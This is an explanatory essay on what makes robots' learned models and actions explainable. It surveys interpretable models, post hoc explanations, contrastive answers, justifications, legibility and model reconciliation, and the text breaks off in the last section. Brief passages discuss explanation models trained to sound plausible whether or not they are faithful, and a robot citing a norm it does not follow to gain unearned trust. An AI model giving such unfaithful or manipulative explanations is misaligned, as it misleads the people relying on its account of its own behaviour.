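# What it means for a robot's learned models to be explainable to people

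## What a robot's policy and learned representation are

Explainability in robotics is the degree to which people can understand a robot's behavior and the models that produce it. The subject has grown as engineers increasingly train robots on recorded examples instead of writing down what they should do in each situation. Training can produce a robot that does its job well even though nobody, including its makers, can state the rule it follows. Roboticists, funders and regulators have asked for such robots to be explainable, but they have not all meant the same thing.

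A robot's policy is the rule that turns what it senses, together with any instruction, into actions. A policy can be as simple as a robot vacuum cleaner backing off and turning whenever its bumper touches something. Roboticists write a policy as π(a | o), the probability of taking action a given observation o. The observation may include camera images, an instruction in words, and readings from the robot's joints.

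*Interpretable Latent Spaces for Learning from Demonstration* (Hristov, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy, 2018) describes a simple sorting task. A person at a table separates juggling balls from orbs, then sorts them by colour into red, yellow and blue, leaving alone the Lego blocks and whiteboard pins on the same table. The robot then has to repeat the task with new things in view, including green objects and a yellow rubber duck. The researchers, at the University of Edinburgh, tested only whether their model recognised the objects, but we can imagine an arm that does the whole task.

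### Variables with names and variables without

An engineer could write the arm's policy by hand. The program would find each object in the camera image, average the colour of its pixels, store the result in a variable called "hue", and do something similar for shape. It would then apply rules such as "if the shape is a juggling ball and the hue is in this range, move to that tray". If the arm put a yellow ball among the red ones, the engineer could look up the hue, find that a warm lamp had shifted yellow towards orange, and adjust a threshold. Every quantity in the program would have a name because the engineer needed one to write the code.

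A hand-written program handles the cases its author thought of, which may not include an object such as a rubber duck. Hristov and colleagues start from the problem that a robot in the open world may face tasks that nobody can specify completely in advance.

Learning from demonstration, which means training a robot on examples of a person doing the task, avoids the need for a full specification. The learner is usually a neural network, which, as the newsletter Construction Physics explains in *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots*, amounts to a series of arrays of numbers called weights. The computer multiplies the input, also an array, by the first array of weights, applies a simple function (a common one replaces negative numbers with zero), and then does the same to the result with the next array. To train the network, the computer repeatedly runs an example through it, measures how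 far the output is from the right answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the gap. For the sorting arm, an example would be a picture of the table with a red ball on it, and the right answer would be the move the person made.

Nobody programs the concept of red into this network. If colour helps to reproduce the person's moves, some combination of numbers inside the network will come to track colour, but no variable is labelled "colour", and there is no guarantee that a single number tracks it alone. *Explainable Autonomous Robots* (Sakai and Nagai, 2021) compares a hand-written model with a trained network, using black as the example. A person can write a model that outputs "black" when a pixel's red, green and blue values are all zero, and anyone can check that rule. A trained network also outputs "black", but based on some internal factor that a person cannot read.

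### Representation and latent space

The network uses the camera image to compute an internal description of what is in front of the robot, called a representation. In the Edinburgh model, the input is a colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels with three colour values per pixel, and the network reduces these 30,000 numbers to four. In symbols, the representation is z = f(o), where o is the picture and f is the part of the network that reduces it. A policy built on this representation picks its action as a = g(z), so it cannot use any information that f discards.

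Four numbers fix a point in a four-dimensional space, as two numbers fix a point on a map. This space is called the latent space, and each picture corresponds to a point in it. The layout of these points matters in two ways.

One property of a representation is how close together it places different pictures. If a red ball shifts slightly to the left in a picture, many of the 30,000 pixel values change, although a person would call it the same ball in nearly the same spot. A useful representation gives both pictures almost the same four numbers. A representation's grouping is the set of things it places close together, and so treats as alike.

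Pictures of table-top objects differ in colour, type, size and position, and each of these is a factor of variation. If a representation describes each picture with four numbers, one number may track only colour, so that it changes when a blue ball replaces a red one but not when the ball moves. Or colour may affect all four numbers, mixed with size and position. Researchers call a representation disentangled when each factor has its own separate dimension or part.

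### Vision-language-action models

The sorting network is tiny by present standards. Many current robots run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large neural network that maps camera images and a verbal instruction to robot actions. Engineers usually make one by taking a network that has learned from the web to answer questions about pictures and training it further on robot demonstrations. Google's RT-2, announced in July 2023, was the first. According to Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, when RT-2 was given a request such as moving a cola can to a photograph of Taylor Swift, it output eight numbers that gave the gripper a target position, an angle and a degree of opening. The arm moved a few inches, the camera took a new picture, and the cycle repeated. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) reports that most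 recent VLAs have between 3 and 7 billion weights and other adjustable numbers. As in the sorting network, none of these numbers comes with a name.

VLAs are now very common among robot laboratories and start-ups. Construction Physics lists Figure, Unitree, Physical Intelligence and Nvidia among the companies that use them. They are less common in paid work. In November 2026 Google DeepMind reported that a humanoid running its newest VLA, Gemini Robotics 2.5, had sorted metal brackets into trays on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success, but this was a pilot, as Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) notes. The warehouse-robot company Nomagic uses a VLA in live warehouses and credits it with halving the interventions caused by its robots' own errors, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots*.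 No one seems to have counted VLA-driven robots, but humanoid shipments are a rough proxy. El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) reports that of the 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, only 12.8% went to manufacturing, while over 60% went to entertainment or to research and data collection. By comparison, the world's factories had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*.

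There are also alternatives to VLAs. Kadam and Parsa describe world-action models, which predict upcoming camera images along with the actions, and they mention two general-purpose Gemini 4 models that control robot arms by writing and running code. Such code can again have named variables, unlike the network that writes it.

### Three things to explain

Someone who asks for an explainable robot may want an explanation of a single action (one particular a), of the whole policy (the complete rule that leads from o to a), or of the representation the policy uses (the function f).

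Sakai and Nagai give an everyday example of explaining a single action. A user asks a robot for a cold fizzy drink, and it heads for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. If the user asks why, a good answer is that a younger brother drank the cold one that morning. This answer doesn't describe the inside of a network. They treat making a whole policy transparent, by showing what the robot has learned to do in which state, as a separate problem. They treat finding the unreadable basis of a network's judgement as a third problem, and think this is useful only for debugging, and so only for experts.

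An explanation can make a robot's action clear without making its policy clear. When the sorting arm lifts a red juggling ball and sets it down among the other red juggling balls, an engineer can explain that the ball is red and that the teacher put red ones there. This will probably satisfy the teacher, who still can't tell from it what the arm will do with a green ball or the duck.

Suppose someone then tries the arm on every object in the laboratory and finds that one sentence predicts each placement: juggling balls go to the left and orbs to the right, each sorted by colour. The policy is then clear for those objects, but the representation may be as obscure as before. If every orb in the room is shiny and every juggling ball matt, a network that responds to shine will behave the same as one that responds to shape until someone tries a matt orb. Similarly, a large model's high test score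 may not show how much the model depends on where objects are. Kadam and Parsa cite tests of two well-known VLAs, OpenVLA and π0, which both scored above 90% on a standard simulated benchmark but fell to 0% when the testers moved objects slightly from their positions in training.

Conversely, an engineer can understand the representation and still be unable to explain the action. Suppose the engineer knows that, of the four numbers, one stands for colour, one for type and two for position. The arm picks up a ball, and the values correctly identify it as a red juggling ball, but the arm drops it in the blue tray. The fault lies in g, the part that turns the representation into movement. Perhaps the teacher once made that mistake during a demonstration and the network copied it.

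### The two requirements of 2018

Hristov and colleagues wrote that roboticists recognised that the models and policies of autonomous robots "should be explainable". They cited a 2016 call for research from DARPA, the US defence research agency, whose explainable-AI programme partly funded their work. People want explanations for reasons ranging from easier teaching to accountability after an accident. The paper sets two requirements for a robot's grounded models, meaning models that tie words such as "red" to what the sensors register. The similarity by which a model groups items "must align with corresponding human notions", and the factors of variation in the model "should be understandable to a human expert".

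Both requirements apply to the representation. A robot could meet them and its user could still need an explanation of why the ball is in the blue tray.

They also differ from each other. The table shows this with four objects, each described by two numbers. Layout A uses the first number for colour and the second for type. Layout B is layout A rotated by 45 degrees, so each of its numbers mixes colour and type.

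| Object | Layout A | Layout B |
|---|---|---|
| Red juggling ball | (1, 1) | (1.4, 0) |
| Red orb | (1, −1) | (0, −1.4) |
| Blue juggling ball | (−1, 1) | (0, 1.4) |
| Blue orb | (−1, −1) | (−1.4, 0) |

Rotating a layout does not change the distances between its points, so the red ball lies 2 units from the red orb and about 2.8 from the blue orb in both layouts. If the groupings in layout A match a person's, so do those in layout B. But a person can say what the first number means in layout A and would struggle to do so in layout B. A representation can also have a dimension that anyone would recognise as brightness, yet group objects differently from a person. For example, it might place a pale yellow ball next to a pale blue one because they are similarly bright, which no one sorting by colour would do.

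The paper leaves open whether a robot has to meet both demands. It introduces them with "for instance", joins them with "or", and presents them as "safe to claim" without arguing for either at length. It also acknowledges that what it means to interpret and explain is "a topic of active debate". Its training method aims at both demands by tying each of the teacher's concepts to its own dimension and separating, along that dimension, things the teacher labeled differently.

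## Four things that have been called explaining a robot

The terms used in robotics do little to distinguish different demands for explanation. Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues*, reviewed 32 papers and found that their titles used six terms, including transparency, predictability and communicability, for what looked like much the same ability. The same word can also have different meanings. Their review uses "justification" for a robot's account of its reasoning, while Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, uses it for an account of why a decision is good, which may leave out how the decision was made.

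People who ask for an explanation of a robot may want any of four things:

- An interpretable model is one whose own workings a person can follow.
- A post hoc explanation is an account produced after the fact for a model whose workings a person cannot follow.
- An answer to a why-question tells a particular person why the robot did one thing instead of another that the person expected.
- A justification names the norm or value that makes the action acceptable.

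One sentence from a robot can be more than one of these kinds of explanation, but the kinds are different. Suppose a robot asked for a cold drink goes to the pantry instead of the refrigerator. Sakai and Nagai list several questions its user might ask. To "what are you doing?", the robot can answer that it is getting a drink from the pantry. To "how will it be cold?", it can answer that it will pour the drink into a cup and add ice. They give two answers to "why?": the user's younger brother drank the cold one this morning, or the robot wants the user to have a cold one when going out later.

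These two answers follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between "how come?" and "what for?". Planets are round because of physics, not for any purpose, whereas ball bearings are round because their designers needed them to be. The two answers also seem to describe different situations, since the cold drink is gone from the kitchen in one and presumably still there for later in the other. Suppose for now that the brother drank it.

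### Models a person can follow

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers kept calling models interpretable without defining the word. He separated transparency, or how a model works, from post hoc interpretability, or what else people can learn from it. He divided transparency into three properties. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation to the output. It is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand the training procedure, for example well enough to prove that it will reach a unique solution.

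Researchers still use this division, although its terms have changed meaning. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies "algorithmic transparency" to the steps from a model's input to its output, whereas the term used to apply to training.

A robot with an interpretable model could show the user a program such as this: if someone wants a cold drink and the refrigerator has one, go to the refrigerator; otherwise go to the pantry, and add ice if the drink should be cold. A user who knows that the refrigerator is empty can use the program to work out where the robot will go today and tomorrow. The program doesn't show who emptied the refrigerator, whether the robot was right to believe that it was empty, or whether the rule is a good one for the household.

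A real household robot would need a much longer program. Lipton argues that linear models, lists of rules and decision trees are not interpretable in themselves, because a big enough one can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions where each answer determines the next. Any single decision passes through only a few questions, even if the whole tree has thousands. A user might therefore trace the trip to the pantry without understanding the policy as a whole.

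Naming every part of a model doesn't guarantee that people will understand it either. Lipton gives the example of a linear model that predicts flu risk from a list of facts about a patient. The weight on vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the list also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Someone who sees a positive weight might wrongly conclude that vaccines cause flu.

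### Accounts produced afterwards

Lipton's examples of post hoc interpretation include explanations in words, pictures of what a network has learned, and similar past cases. To explain its trip to the pantry, a robot might show the most similar demonstration from its training, in which a person opened the refrigerator, found no drink and walked to the pantry. Or it might display a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the camera image where a change would most affect the output. Lipton warns that such a map is only local, and that moving a single pixel may produce a very different one.

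Post hoc methods let engineers keep whichever model performs best and explain it afterwards, but the explanation may not be faithful, meaning that it may not describe what actually produced the action. Lipton describes a system in which one model chooses the moves in a game, while another learns to produce the kind of explanation that human players gave. Training rewards the second model for sounding like those players, whether or not its explanations match how the first model chose the moves.

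Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, built a system that describes a robot's controller in terms chosen by people. It can describe hand-written controllers and also ones that learned by trial and error, including neural networks. Someone first writes a set of predicates, which are yes-or-no tests on the robot's situation, each with an English phrase attached. One might be "the refrigerator has a fizzy drink in it". Given the question "when do you do X?", the system works as follows:

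1. It matches the question to a template and picks out the action X.
2. From a model of the controller's behaviour, built by observing it run, it collects the situations in which the controller does X and those in which it does something else.
3. It applies every predicate to every situation, so that each situation becomes a row of yeses and noes.
4. It looks for the shortest combination of predicates, joined by "and", "or" and "not", that is true when the controller does X and false when it doesn't.
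5. It assembles the attached phrases into a sentence.

Suppose the user asks the drinks robot when it goes to the pantry, and that its behaviour, described with two predicates, looks like this:

| Fizzy drink in the refrigerator? | User wants it cold? | Where the robot goes |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Refrigerator |
| Yes | No | Pantry |
| No | Yes | Pantry |
| No | No | Pantry |

The robot goes to the pantry in three of the four rows. In the last two rows, the refrigerator has no drink, whatever the user wants. In the second and fourth, the user doesn't need the drink cold, whatever the refrigerator holds. These two conditions cover all three pantry rows and exclude the refrigerator row, so the answer is "I go to the pantry when the refrigerator has no fizzy drink in it or when you don't need it cold."

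The system can produce this sentence without examining the controller's internal workings. That is convenient when the controller is a neural network, but it also means that the sentence depends on somebody having thought of the right predicates. Without the refrigerator predicate, the first and third rows would look identical even though the robot went to different places.

Even a sentence that fits every observation can mislead. A robot can't see through a refrigerator door. Suppose the brother leaves his glass by the sink whenever he takes the last cold drink, and the network has learned to rely on the glass. The table would be the same. The user would still be told about the refrigerator, and couldn't discover the mistake until the brother washed his glass after taking the last drink and the network got it wrong.

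### Answers to a person's why-question

Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. One of his main findings is that explanations are contrastive. People ask why something happened instead of something else, which Miller, following the philosopher Peter Lipton, calls the foil. Often they leave the foil unsaid. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot explains either choice equally well.

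Similarly, "you asked for a fizzy drink" gives a cause of the robot's trip, but it doesn't answer a user who expected the robot to go to the refrigerator, since the request would have sent it there too. That user needs to hear "your brother drank the cold one." A user who wondered why the robot hadn't gone to the shop would need to hear that there was a drink in the pantry.

According to Miller, explanations are also selective. An event has a vast number of causes, but people expect to hear only one or two. The pantry trip also depended on the robot's battery, the floor plan and the company that built the house, but a helpful robot wouldn't mention these. Miller therefore denies that displaying a chain of causes is the same as explaining an event. The drinks robot's complete program contains everything needed for an answer, but a user would still have to find the relevant line.

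A foil can make the explainer's job easier because, as Peter Lipton argued, one only needs to find a difference between the two cases. Miller imagines a program that identifies arthropods in photographs. Pointing out the six legs is enough to explain why it called something a beetle and not a spider, even though flies and bees also have six legs. But it can be hard to know which foil the person has in mind, and some questions may not have one. Miller cites Van Bouwel and Weber, who hold that people sometimes ask about a plain fact out of curiosity and want the whole causal story, while contrastive questions typically come from surprise. The user in the kitchen is surprised, so the contrastive reading fits.

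*Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning*, by Brandão, Canal and colleagues, describes a way to answer contrastive questions about the output of motion planners, the programs that work out how a robot should move from one position to another. A planner of this kind looks for the lowest-cost trajectory that satisfies a set of constraints, such as not hitting anything. The user asks "why trajectory A rather than B?" and supplies B as a series of positions. If B breaks a constraint, the program finds a nearby trajectory C that doesn't, and asks whether the user meant that one. It then compares costs. If A has the lower cost, the program gives that as the explanation. If it doesn't, the planner missed a better solution, and the program replies that the planner would have needed a different starting guess to find it.

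In one simulated test, a Toyota robot reached for a handle from an angle, and a program had to explain why the robot hadn't approached from the front. The frontal path, which the researchers had drawn, made the robot bump into an object behind it. The program found a similar path without the collision and answered that the angled path was better by the measure used in this test, because it involved less rapid joint movement. In another test, the program explained that the planner had searched for only 10 seconds and would have found the expected route around a table if it had searched for 30.

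Twenty-nine experienced roboticists saw four such explanations and gave each a median satisfaction of 6 out of 7. The reasons their usual planners gave for failing got a median of 4. This is mild evidence, since the participants were experts and satisfaction isn't the same as understanding. One participant thought a lay user would struggle with the wording.

"A has lower cost" also explains rather little. Brandão, Coles and Magazzeni (2021), in *Explaining Path Plan Optimality*, instead explained a route by finding changes to the map that would make the user's expected route the best one. In their user study, people found this more satisfying than citing costs, and it improved their understanding more. The kitchen equivalent would be "I would have gone to the refrigerator if there had been a drink in it." *Why is My Route Different Today?* (2025) presents an efficient algorithm for finding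 what makes the shortest route in traffic differ from the shortest route on empty roads.

These methods work because a planner can calculate the cost of a route it didn't take, but a vision-language-action model has no such explicit cost. To find out whether the empty refrigerator affected where the robot went, someone would have to put a drink back in and see where the robot goes.

### Justifications

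When the brother has finished the cold drink, the robot has little to justify. It could say that the user asked for something cold, that people should get what they ask for where possible, and that ice achieves this. The user still wouldn't know how the robot chose the pantry.

A justification matters more in a slightly different story, where the refrigerator holds a cold can with the brother's name on it, and the robot leaves it there and goes to the pantry. A readable program might contain the line "skip cans with a name on them". Hayes and Shah's method might yield "I go to the pantry when every can in the refrigerator has a name on it." The answer to the user's why-question is that the can has the brother's name on it. None of these includes the justification, which is that the can belongs to him and one shouldn't take other people's things without asking. A robot that avoided labelled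 cans only because stickers interfere with its gripper could truthfully give all three explanations.

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021), in *Explaining in Time*, argue that this gap is serious for robots that share space with people. By "interpretability" they mean a human-readable approximation of an opaque system, which Lipton would call post hoc. They observe that people judge robots by social norms and blame them for violations. If a robot low on power stays still because a child is standing in front of the charger, bystanders need to be told about the child, or they will see only a robot that has failed to recharge. But an explanation that cites a norm is true only if the norm helped determine what the robot did. If it didn't, saying "I'm just trying to help" is, in their words, "crass and manipulative". An approximation fitted to behaviour from outside can't establish that the norm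 played this role, because it captures correlations and not causes. In an example they borrow from philosophy, the length of a flagpole's shadow can be used to calculate the pole's height, but it doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. They conclude that a social robot needs norms in its own decision-making, so that its explanations can refer to them.

They say that explanations are not justifications. They want explanations to include norms because norms are part of what caused the action, not to excuse the robot. This is stricter than Miller's definition, under which a justification needn't describe how the decision was made.

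In their own system, a simulated robot goes shopping with enough money for a pair of glasses or a watch, but not both. It has two rules, written in formal logic: leave the shop with as many items as possible, and never leave with anything unpaid for. The second always takes priority. The robot buys the glasses, and someone asks why it didn't leave with everything. The system looks for the least bad plan in which it would have done so, finds that the plan involves shoplifting, and replies that it could have but would have broken a more important rule. The reply is contrastive, cites a norm, and comes from the same rules the robot used to choose its purchase.

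This works in a very simple world, where the robot can see everything and nothing happens by chance. The person has to phrase questions in particular ways, and the designers had to write down the rules in advance, a limitation that made learning from demonstration attractive.

The best reply to Arnold and colleagues is that they ask more of robots than we ask of each other. Lipton points out that people explain their own conduct post hoc, and that we may decide by one process and explain by another. If someone tells us they left the can because it was their brother's, we don't demand to find that principle in their brain. A robot could also behave acceptably without any concept of a norm. Arnold and colleagues describe a delivery robot in Pittsburgh that waited on a dropped kerb and trapped a student in a wheelchair on the street. The company promised to change the robot's map, which would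 keep that kerb clear even though the robot has no concept of a wheelchair.

The human comparison also counts against the reply. Lipton mentions it partly as a warning, since university admissions decisions that officials attributed to "leadership" or "originality" have often concealed discrimination. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* describes three experiments with 3,596 participants in which a robot's justifications reduced moral disapproval and restored trust more than mere explanations did, even among people who disagreed with the action. A robot that cites a norm it doesn't follow might therefore gain unearned trust.

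The reply rebuts the idea that the norm has to be stored as an explicit rule, but it doesn't answer the weaker demand that the norm affect what the robot does. People can check that without reading the robot's code. In the kitchen, the user could put a price sticker on an unclaimed can, or have the brother say that anyone may take his. A robot that respects ownership will take the can in both cases, and one that merely avoids stickers won't.

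### Is an acting robot a different problem from a classifier?

Sakai and Nagai think that finding the basis of a judgement helps only with debugging, so they treat explaining a robot's actions as a different problem from explaining a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. If a program diagnoses influenza from joint pain, we accept the explanation because it agrees with what we already believe. If it cited a scraped knee, we would reject the explanation, even if the knee really was the basis. Sado, Loo and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*, similarly distinguish "data-driven" from "goal-driven" explainable AI.

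Explaining a robot differs from explaining a classifier. Someone who gives a classifier a photograph already knows what it is doing, but someone who sees a robot set off across the kitchen may need to ask. The robot also has a plan that it carries out over time, and its user may have expected a different one.

But the why-questions look the same. In Miller's imagined conversation, the user asks a program that classifies arthropods why it chose "spider" instead of "beetle", which has the same form as "why the pantry instead of the refrigerator?" The user even gets a "what for?" answer. Asked why it didn't consider an octopus, which also has eight legs, the program replies that its job is to classify arthropods. The influenza example doesn't support a sharp division either. It shows that people want reasons they can connect to what they know, and this is as true of a robot's reasons as of a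 diagnosis. Sakai and Nagai themselves say in a footnote that a diagnosis could be explained as a series of steps, much like a plan, from the virus through the body's immune reaction to the aching joints.

Current robots make the distinction even less clear. At each step, a vision-language-action model such as RT-2 takes a picture and outputs a few numbers, which is close to what a classifier does. One could therefore explain a single arm movement the way one explains a label, but that would not explain why the movements add up to a trip to the pantry. A planner has a goal that it can report, whereas a network that has only learned to copy people's movements may have nothing inside it that corresponds to a goal such as "so that you can have a cold one later".

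### Where the human concepts have to be

Decomposability is the only one of Lipton's three kinds of transparency that requires human concepts inside the robot, because every part must mean something a person can state. A simulatable model only has to be small. Someone with a pencil could work through a network of a dozen weights and correctly predict "pantry" without knowing what any weight stands for. Algorithmic transparency is about training and does not require the parts to mean anything.

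A post hoc explanation can use concepts that the robot's controller does not. Hayes and Shah's predicates, for example, are outside the controller, which need not use them. Answers to why-questions can also use such concepts, but the person's foil, the alternative they ask about, must be put in terms the robot can use. In Brandão and colleagues' experiments, the person had to do this by specifying the expected trajectory in terms of the robot's joints. A robot that can take "why not the refrigerator?" in plain words must connect "refrigerator" to its own plans. Partly for this reason, Sakai and Nagai require a robot to have a set of states and actions that make sense to people, though it may keep these separate from the ones it uses to act.

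A justification in Miller's sense also needs human concepts only in its wording. Arnold and colleagues defend a version in which the robot itself must reason with such concepts, as their shopping robot does when it plans with "holding" and "bought".

The two requirements that Hristov and colleagues set in 2018 concern the robot's internal workings. One, that the factors of variation be understandable, is close to decomposability, applied to the representation. The other, that the robot group things as people do, doesn't correspond to any of the four notions, but it affects one kind of post hoc explanation. When a robot explains itself by showing the most similar case from its training, its representation determines which case counts as similar. For example, a robot that groups kitchens by the light from the window may answer a question about the pantry by showing a demonstration of someone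 washing dishes in similar light.

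## Explanation as closing the gap between a robot's plan and a person's expectation

Someone who expects the drinks robot to go to the refrigerator, and sees it go there, has no reason to ask why. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions in advance, have built a theory of explanation on this observation. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) starts from two models. The robot plans with the first, which lists the current situation, the goal, and what each action requires, changes and costs. The second is the person's idea of the first. The robot's plan π, which has the lowest cost in its own model, needs explaining only when it costs more in the person's model, M_H, than the best plan there: C(π, M_H) > C*(M_H).

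Earlier programs explained a plan entirely in terms of the robot's own model, an approach Chakraborti and colleagues compare to a soliloquy. Explaining only what surprises the user is also more practical because, according to Sakai and Nagai, a robot that explained everything it did would give its user more information than anyone could take in.

The robot can close the gap by changing its behaviour to fit the person's model, or by correcting that model so that the behaviour makes sense.

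### Explicable, legible and predictable behaviour

Roboticists have used several overlapping words for behaviour that people can make sense of. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, sort out three of them:

- Behaviour is explicable if it is close to what the observer expects, given a goal that the observer knows.
- Behaviour is legible if it narrows down which goal the robot is pursuing.
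- Behaviour is predictable if, given the goal, the part already seen narrows down how the robot will do the rest.

Explicability, legibility and predictability are matters of degree, and Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) define a score for each in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*. Explicability falls as the robot's plan gets further from the nearest plan the person expects. Legibility falls as more goals remain possible. Predictability is inversely proportional to the number of ways left to finish, so a robot with four ways left scores a quarter of what it would with one.

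Behaviour can have any one of these properties without the other two. Suppose a refrigerator and a sink stand side by side at the far end of a large kitchen, with chairs scattered across the floor, and the robot sets off straight towards them. This start is explicable, because a person who knows that the robot is going to the refrigerator sees what they expected. It has neither of the other two properties, because the robot could still weave between the chairs in several equally short ways, and a person who doesn't know the goal can't tell whether it is the refrigerator or the sink.

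If the robot instead swings wide to the refrigerator's side of the room, the sink becomes an unlikely goal. But nobody expected the detour, and there are still several ways through the chairs, so the movement is only legible. Or the robot might leave the kitchen and enter a narrow back corridor that comes out at the far end. Once it is in the corridor, there is only one way to finish, but the route is needlessly long and leads to the sink as well as the refrigerator, so the movement is only predictable.

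A robot can have a good reason for taking a route that an observer finds inexplicable. In an example from Chakraborti and colleagues, a robot avoids the direct path to its goal because its outstretched arm might hit a wall, a risk the observer doesn't know about.

### Inferring a goal from a movement

The mathematics of legibility comes from research on robot arms. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, assume that people expect a robot to reach its goal efficiently. Efficiency means low cost, and the cost of a path could simply be its length. People don't expect perfection, so a costlier path is still possible in their eyes, but exponentially less likely. From this assumption and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, it follows that an observer who has watched the robot move from its start S to a point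 Q should give a goal G the probability

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C(path so far) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

Here P(G) is the goal's probability before the robot moves, and V_G(Q) is the lowest cost of any route from Q to G. The ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1 across all the goals. Together, the three costs give how much more the whole trip to G will now cost, at best, than the lowest-cost trip from the start.

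Suppose the drinks robot starts 4 metres from both the refrigerator and the pantry, and the cost is the distance in metres. It rolls 1.5 metres, which leaves it 3 metres from the refrigerator and 5 metres from the pantry. If it continues to the refrigerator, the whole trip will be 4.5 metres, or 0.5 more than the shortest route. If it continues to the pantry, the whole trip will be 6.5 metres, or 2.5 more. Since exp(−0.5) is about 0.607 and exp(−2.5) is about 0.082, an observer who initially thought both goals equally likely should now give the refrigerator a probability of 0.607 / (0.607 + 0.082), or about 0.88.

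A motion planner can use the formula in reverse and choose a path that makes the true goal probable as early as possible. An arm reaching for the object on the right then curves out to the right, away from the object on the left. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare this to handwriting. People try to write legibly for others, but nobody expects neat writing in a private diary. Dragan and Srinivasa call motion "predictable" when it matches what the observer expects, which is what the planning researchers call explicable. Experiments by Dragan and colleagues confirmed that making the goal clear early can conflict with moving as the observer expects.

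The formula depends only on the difference between the two extra costs, so if the robot first drove 10 metres in circles and then stopped at the same spot, the observer should still give the refrigerator a probability of 0.88. Real observers seem to react differently. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, showed people arm movements with different amounts of exaggeration. Exaggeration made the goal significantly clearer up to a limit, beyond which the movement confused people and made them significantly less confident that they knew what the robot intended. The researchers therefore cap how far a path may depart from the expected one.

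Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, suggest that the original formula leaves out a hypothesis that observers also consider, namely that they may not know how the robot works or that it may have broken down. Under this hypothesis, every path has the same small probability. Suppose it adds 0.05 to the sum in the example. After the 1.5-metre movement, the refrigerator's probability falls only from 0.88 to 0.82. After the 10 metres of circling, the observer should be more than 99.9% sure that the added hypothesis is true.

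With this addition, the same movement can be clear to one person and confusing to another. In their example, an office robot that can't turn back passes the last turn it could take to reach the mail. A manager who knows that the robot fetches only coffee or mail can infer that it is going for the coffee, but one who isn't sure what else it does, and sees a bin further along its path, can't tell whether it is going for the coffee or the bin.

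### Correcting the person's model

The robot can also keep its plan and explain it. In model reconciliation, the robot looks for the smallest set of corrections ε to the person's model M_H that makes its plan π a lowest-cost plan in the corrected model, so that C(π, M_H + ε) = C*(M_H + ε). A search program starts from the person's model, tries corrections taken from the robot's model, and stops when it finds the smallest set that works.

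Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate this with Fetch, a wheeled robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. To move a block, Fetch picks it up, tucks its arm, drives, and puts the block down. A person who doesn't know what Fetch must do before driving expects it to skip the tucking. The person's model lacks three facts that are in Fetch's model: driving requires a tucked arm, driving requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm lowers the torso. Telling the person the first fact is enough to explain the plan, because they would then choose the same four actions.

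This explanation leaves out the torso. If the person later learns only that driving requires a lowered torso, they will expect a separate crouching step, and Fetch's plan will look wrong again. The theory therefore distinguishes the shortest explanation that works now from the shortest one that no further correction can invalidate. For Fetch, the second kind needs two corrections: that driving requires a tucked arm and that tucking lowers the torso.

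Suppose we measure the drinks robot's plans by their number of actions. The robot needs three actions to go to the refrigerator, take a drink and bring it to the user. It needs five to go to the pantry, take a drink, pour it, add ice and bring it to the user. The user has two false beliefs, that the refrigerator contains a fizzy drink and that it contains milk.

| Correction to the user's model | Cheapest plan in that model | Is the pantry trip now expected? |
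|---|---|---|
| None | Refrigerator, 3 actions | No |
| There is no milk | Refrigerator, 3 actions | No |
| There is no fizzy drink in the refrigerator | Pantry, 5 actions | Yes |

The robot should therefore tell the user that there is no fizzy drink in the refrigerator, without mentioning the milk. If the user also believes that the ice has run out, this correction alone would leave them thinking they can't get a cold drink, so the robot also has to tell them that there is ice in the freezer.

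Sakai and Nagai's robot gives a slightly different answer, that the user's brother drank the cold one. This also explains how the refrigerator came to be empty, and a planning model of the current situation doesn't contain that history. The robot's other answer, that it is saving the cold drink for later, corrects what the user thinks the robot's goal is. Model reconciliation can produce that answer too, since goals are part of the model.

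The method assumes that the robot has a copy of the user's model in the same format as its own, and that the user is as good as the robot at finding the best plan. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that a real robot would have to learn the user's model. Sreedharan et al. (2019), in *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, avoid writing out that model by training a simple program to predict which pieces of information will help. Requiring the best plan is also a problem for robots that have to handle continuous quantities, such as time and speed, along with discrete choices. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) points out that no algorithm can find the best plan for every system of this kind, and questions whether a plan has to be the best for a robot to explain it.

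### How people respond to these explanations

In a follow-up also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) ran two experiments about a robot searching a building after a disaster. The robot knows where the rubble is, but the human commander outside has an outdated map.

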